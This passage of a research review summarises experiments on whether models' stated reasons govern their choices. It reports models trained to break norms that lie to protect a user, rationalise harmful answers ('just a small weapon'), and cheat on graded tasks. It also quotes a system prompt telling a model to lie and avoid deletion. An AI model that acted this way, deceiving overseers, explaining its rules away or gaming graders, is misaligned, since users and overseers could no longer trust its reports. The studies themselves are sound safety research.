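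In the first test, each model read 1,819 new situations and wrote a rule of thumb and then an action for each. The paper defines a "misalignment rate" but reports no figure under that name. The closest figures are the shares of answers that another model judged to be at odds with the original norm:

| Model | No extra training | Norm-following training | Norm-breaking training |
|---|---|---|---|
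| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 8.5% | 16.9% | 63.6% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 4.8% | 17.1% | 50.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 46.1% | 34.2% | 66.7% |

The effects of norm-breaking training clearly carried over to new situations. But LLaMA and Qwen also did worse after training on the original rules, so fine-tuning itself probably did some damage. For LLaMA, this damage was about 8 points, far less than the 55 points that norm-breaking training added.

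The reasons changed with the actions. After norm-breaking training, the action nearly always matched the stated rule in answers that went against the norm. For LLaMA, 63.4% of all answers went against the norm with a matching rule and action, and only 0.2% did so with a mismatch. Norm-following training produced more mismatches, in about a quarter of LLaMA's answers. The two judging models agreed only weakly about which answers were mismatched, so the one-quarter figure is uncertain.

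Someone who checked only whether an agent's reasons fit its actions would therefore have rated the norm-breaking LLaMA as more consistent than the norm-following one. An agent that offers 5% and explains that generosity invites exploitation would also pass this check.

### A hundred dilemmas

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the models 100 dilemmas, each with two options. In half of them, an AI assistant discovers a secret that its user is keeping from a partner, and must either conceal or reveal it. In the other half, an AI administrator finds that favouritism decided an appointment, and must either stay silent or leak the evidence. Every prompt asked for a choice and a rationale.

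The researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. In a neutral version, they asked only for the choice and the rationale. In another, they called truth the highest good and told the model to choose it over keeping a secret. In a third, they told the model to protect its user, lie if necessary and avoid deletion.

Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 180 rationales per model by hand, 20 for each combination of training and prompt, without knowing which condition each came from. With the neutral prompt, 40% of LLaMA's rationales before any extra training were about rules and confidentiality, and 40% were about moral principles. After norm-breaking training, 85% were about self-interest.

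Qwen's rationales shifted less, with around 70% still citing moral principles after norm-breaking training. The share of Pixtral's rationales citing self-interest reached about 65%, but many of its answers were incoherent, including more than half of those it gave before any extra training.

The system prompts could override these differences. Under the truth prompt, all 60 of LLaMA's sampled rationales cited moral principles, including those from the copy trained to break norms. Under the loyalty prompt, 85% of the rationales from LLaMA without extra training were about self-interest, the same share that norm-breaking training had produced without any prompt.

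The prompt seems to have influenced the rationales more than the training did. But the training was light, at most 300 steps with a method that freezes the original weights and adds a small set of new ones. The prompts also told the models which option to choose. A model that obeys an order to tell the truth will write about truth, but that doesn't show that writing about truth would have changed its choice.

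### What these rationales can tell us

The results of this experiment show what justifications look like after different kinds of training. They can't show how asking for a justification affects the choice, because every condition required one and there are no direct answers to compare with.

The required format also put the choice before the rationale, so the rationale couldn't have affected the choice. The norm-breaking copies may have chosen to conceal for some other reason and then written about reputation because their training examples often mentioned it. "Protect" appeared 1,536 times in the norm-breaking training text and "reputation" 1,303 times, and both words were nearly absent from the norm-following text.

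The labels also need careful interpretation. In one dilemma, an employee called Dave is mining cryptocurrency on a company server, and his AI assistant has to answer a question from the IT department. The norm-breaking LLaMA lied to protect Dave's privacy and reputation. The researchers counted this as self-interest because their category includes protecting the user, but it might also be called loyalty.

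It is also unclear which option counts as misbehaviour. Nguyen and colleagues treat concealment as the safe choice when they describe the design, because it respects privacy, but as the sign of a misaligned model when they discuss the results. Any misalignment rate for the dilemmas would depend on which interpretation a reader accepts.

In the published examples, Qwen lied for Dave with or without extra training, and the reasons it gave hardly differed between the copies. An employer could not have told from those reasons which copy had learned to break norms.

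### One choice with several explanations

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) created a stronger conflict in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught a five-rule constitution to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model that reasons before it answers. The rules included being honest, favouring America, preferring certain cheeses and not helping anyone cause serious harm.

The constitution had three versions, and a separate copy of the model learned each one. The bare version only stated the rules. The assigned version told the model to follow them because its constitution said so. The value-based version derived the other four rules from the one about America. For example, it said that an AI that helps people hurt each other would make the world trust American technology less.

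The copies learned the reasons along with the rules. All three recommended Monterey Jack over the French cheese Époisses. When the researchers asked why, one copy cited its constitution, another cited the benefit to American dairies, and the copy given only the rules wrote that the cheese is mild and melts well.

These explanations match the training, but each copy might have chosen Monterey Jack without using any reason. Under the value-based constitution, the model should think more highly of a foreign cheese if its production moved to Wisconsin, while under the assigned one, new facts about a cheese should change nothing. An experimenter could test this by telling both copies that a dairy in Wisconsin now makes Époisses. If only the copy with the value-based rules then thought more highly of it, its stated reason would be guiding its choice.

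### Rewarding the model for breaking its rule

Khursheed and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests, but only when the request was written as a maths problem. This went directly against the rule on harm, which stated that a harmful request stays harmful however it is phrased. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to new requests of this kind:

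| | Before | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b without a constitution | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Copies trained on a constitution | 1.4% or less | 60% | 85–91% |

The constitution slowed the change but didn't prevent it. When the researchers kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on the other prompts in training, the copies still gave harmful answers 65% of the time after 120 steps.

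The models' reasoning about harm is unlikely to have caused the slowdown. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the bare constitution with the harm rule removed. After 60 steps it gave harmful answers 58.7% of the time, within the range of 55.0% to 64.3% for the copies that had learned the rule. Something about the training in general slowed the change, and the rule against harm apparently did not slow it further.

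### Arguing the rule away

By the end of this training, the reasoning before 92% of the harmful answers from copies with a constitution included an argument that the rules didn't cover the request. One trace described a shiv as "just a small weapon". Asked about using stolen credit card details, one copy reasoned that nobody would be physically hurt, and another that the user only wanted an analysis.

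Only 34% of the harmful answers from the model without a constitution came after this kind of argument. The model often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem.

Part of the gap arises because traces from the copies with a constitution more often included a judgement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer it. About 86% of their traces in harmful cases did, compared with 24% for the other model. Even among these traces, the copies with a constitution narrowed the rule far more often, in about 72% compared with 25%.

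These percentages cover only harmful answers. A model that considers its rule and still gives a harmful answer must have set the rule aside, either by narrowing it or by ignoring it. To measure how often considering the rule led to a refusal, researchers would also have to count the traces that came before refusals.

The reward helps explain where the arguments came from. The judge that assigned it had access only to the final answer, not the trace. On these requests, traces that ended in refusal received little reward, while traces that narrowed the rule and then answered could receive a lot. Reinforcement learning would make such arguments more common even if nobody rewarded them directly. The same could happen to a bargaining agent that earns more by offering 30.

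*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B when the constitution was in the prompt. As training moved the model away from the constitution's principles, its reasoning increasingly misrepresented those principles to justify its choices.

### Whether knowing the reason for a rule helped

Khursheed and colleagues used the three constitutions to test whether stating the value behind a rule makes a model harder to corrupt. The copy with the value-based rules ended up about as harmful as the others, and its reasoning explained away its rule about as often and in much the same way.

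This seems to contradict the finding by Li and colleagues that models reinterpreted rules less when the rules were explained. However, their models faced temptations in a test, and nobody had rewarded them for giving in. An explanation might help a model resist a bad argument it meets once, but not one that hundreds of rounds of training have rewarded.

The kind of explanation may also matter. Concern for the victim is a clearer reason not to help a thief than concern for America's lead in AI. A model that rejected the stated reason, or found that it didn't apply, would lose its reason to follow the rule. The experiment can't rule out that a better reason would have had a larger effect. It also covered only one small model, with one round of constitution training for each version.

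In one variation, the copy with the assigned rules did better than the other two. The researchers rewarded the copies for following the constitution on ordinary prompts but for being helpful on every prompt written as maths. After 60 steps, the copy with the assigned rules gave harmful answers in 25% to 31% of cases across its training runs, compared with 45% to 65% for the others. Under its constitution, arguments for an exception, however compelling, were a matter for OpenAI. Perhaps a model that refuses to discuss exceptions is less likely to reason its way to one. But the advantage didn't appear across the other settings, so it may be specific to this one.

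### Making the model check its constitution first

After 60 steps of the harmful training, Khursheed and colleagues ran the closest test of requiring reasons under a principle that forbids the trained behaviour. They wrote the opening of the model's trace and let the model continue. In one condition, they wrote that the model would check the request against its constitution. In the control, they wrote that it would restate the problem. Both openings added a similar amount of text, so length can't explain a difference between the conditions.

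The constitution opening reduced harmful answers in 11 of the 12 trained models. Across 3,458 pairs of answers, the two openings led to different outcomes in 677. In 524 of those pairs, the model refused after the constitution opening and answered after the control, which leaves 153 where the reverse happened. The net reduction is therefore

$$\frac{524 - 153}{3458} \approx 0.107,$$

or about 11 percentage points. That is a real effect of what the model had to reason about, since the weights and the request were the same. It is also small next to the rise from about 1% to 60% that the training had caused.

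In another condition, the researchers put the whole constitution in the prompt and told the models to analyse the request in light of it. This lowered the rate of harmful answers in all 12 models, but most of the effect of the harmful training remained. This condition changed the instructions as well as the reasoning, so the comparison of openings is the cleaner test.

The models were reasoning in private, so neither test measures the effect of having a reader.

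### Do the reasons follow the policy or constrain it?

These results could mean that the models fit their reasons to the trained policy, as in motivated reasoning. The rationales in *Follow the Norm* took on the vocabulary of the training data, and the copies of gpt-oss-20b cited their rule only to explain why it didn't apply. Probes can also predict choices from the first token of a trace, which fits this interpretation.

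On the other reading, having to give reasons constrains what the agent does as long as those reasons conflict only weakly with its trained behaviour. The constitution opening turned some harmful answers into refusals, presumably where the trained tendency to give them was weakest.

The rules also held up better on tasks unlike those where the opposing reward applied. In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The copies with a constitution learned to cheat on new coding tasks. But on written tasks unlike those in training, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful", they cheated about half as often as the original model after the same training. Nobody tested these copies without a reasoning trace, so it is unclear whether reasoning about the rule reduced their cheating on the written tasks.

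The two readings could describe one mechanism acting on trained preferences of different strengths. Suppose that stating a reason against an offer of 30 divides the odds of that offer by 7, whatever they were before. An agent that offers 30 in 60% of cases has odds of 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 7 gives about 0.21 to 1, so it would offer 30 only 18% of the time. An agent that offers 30 in 99% of cases has odds of 99 to 1, and after the same division would still offer 30 in 93% of cases. To an observer, the reason would appear to govern the first agent's choice but have little effect on the second's.

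The odds in this example are invented, and the effect of a real reason may depend on how strongly the behaviour was trained. An experimenter could test this by training a bargaining agent to offer 30, saving copies at several points during training, and asking each copy to justify its offers by the principle of equal claims. If the account above is right, the early copies should move towards 50, while the late ones should keep offering 30 and reinterpret the principle.
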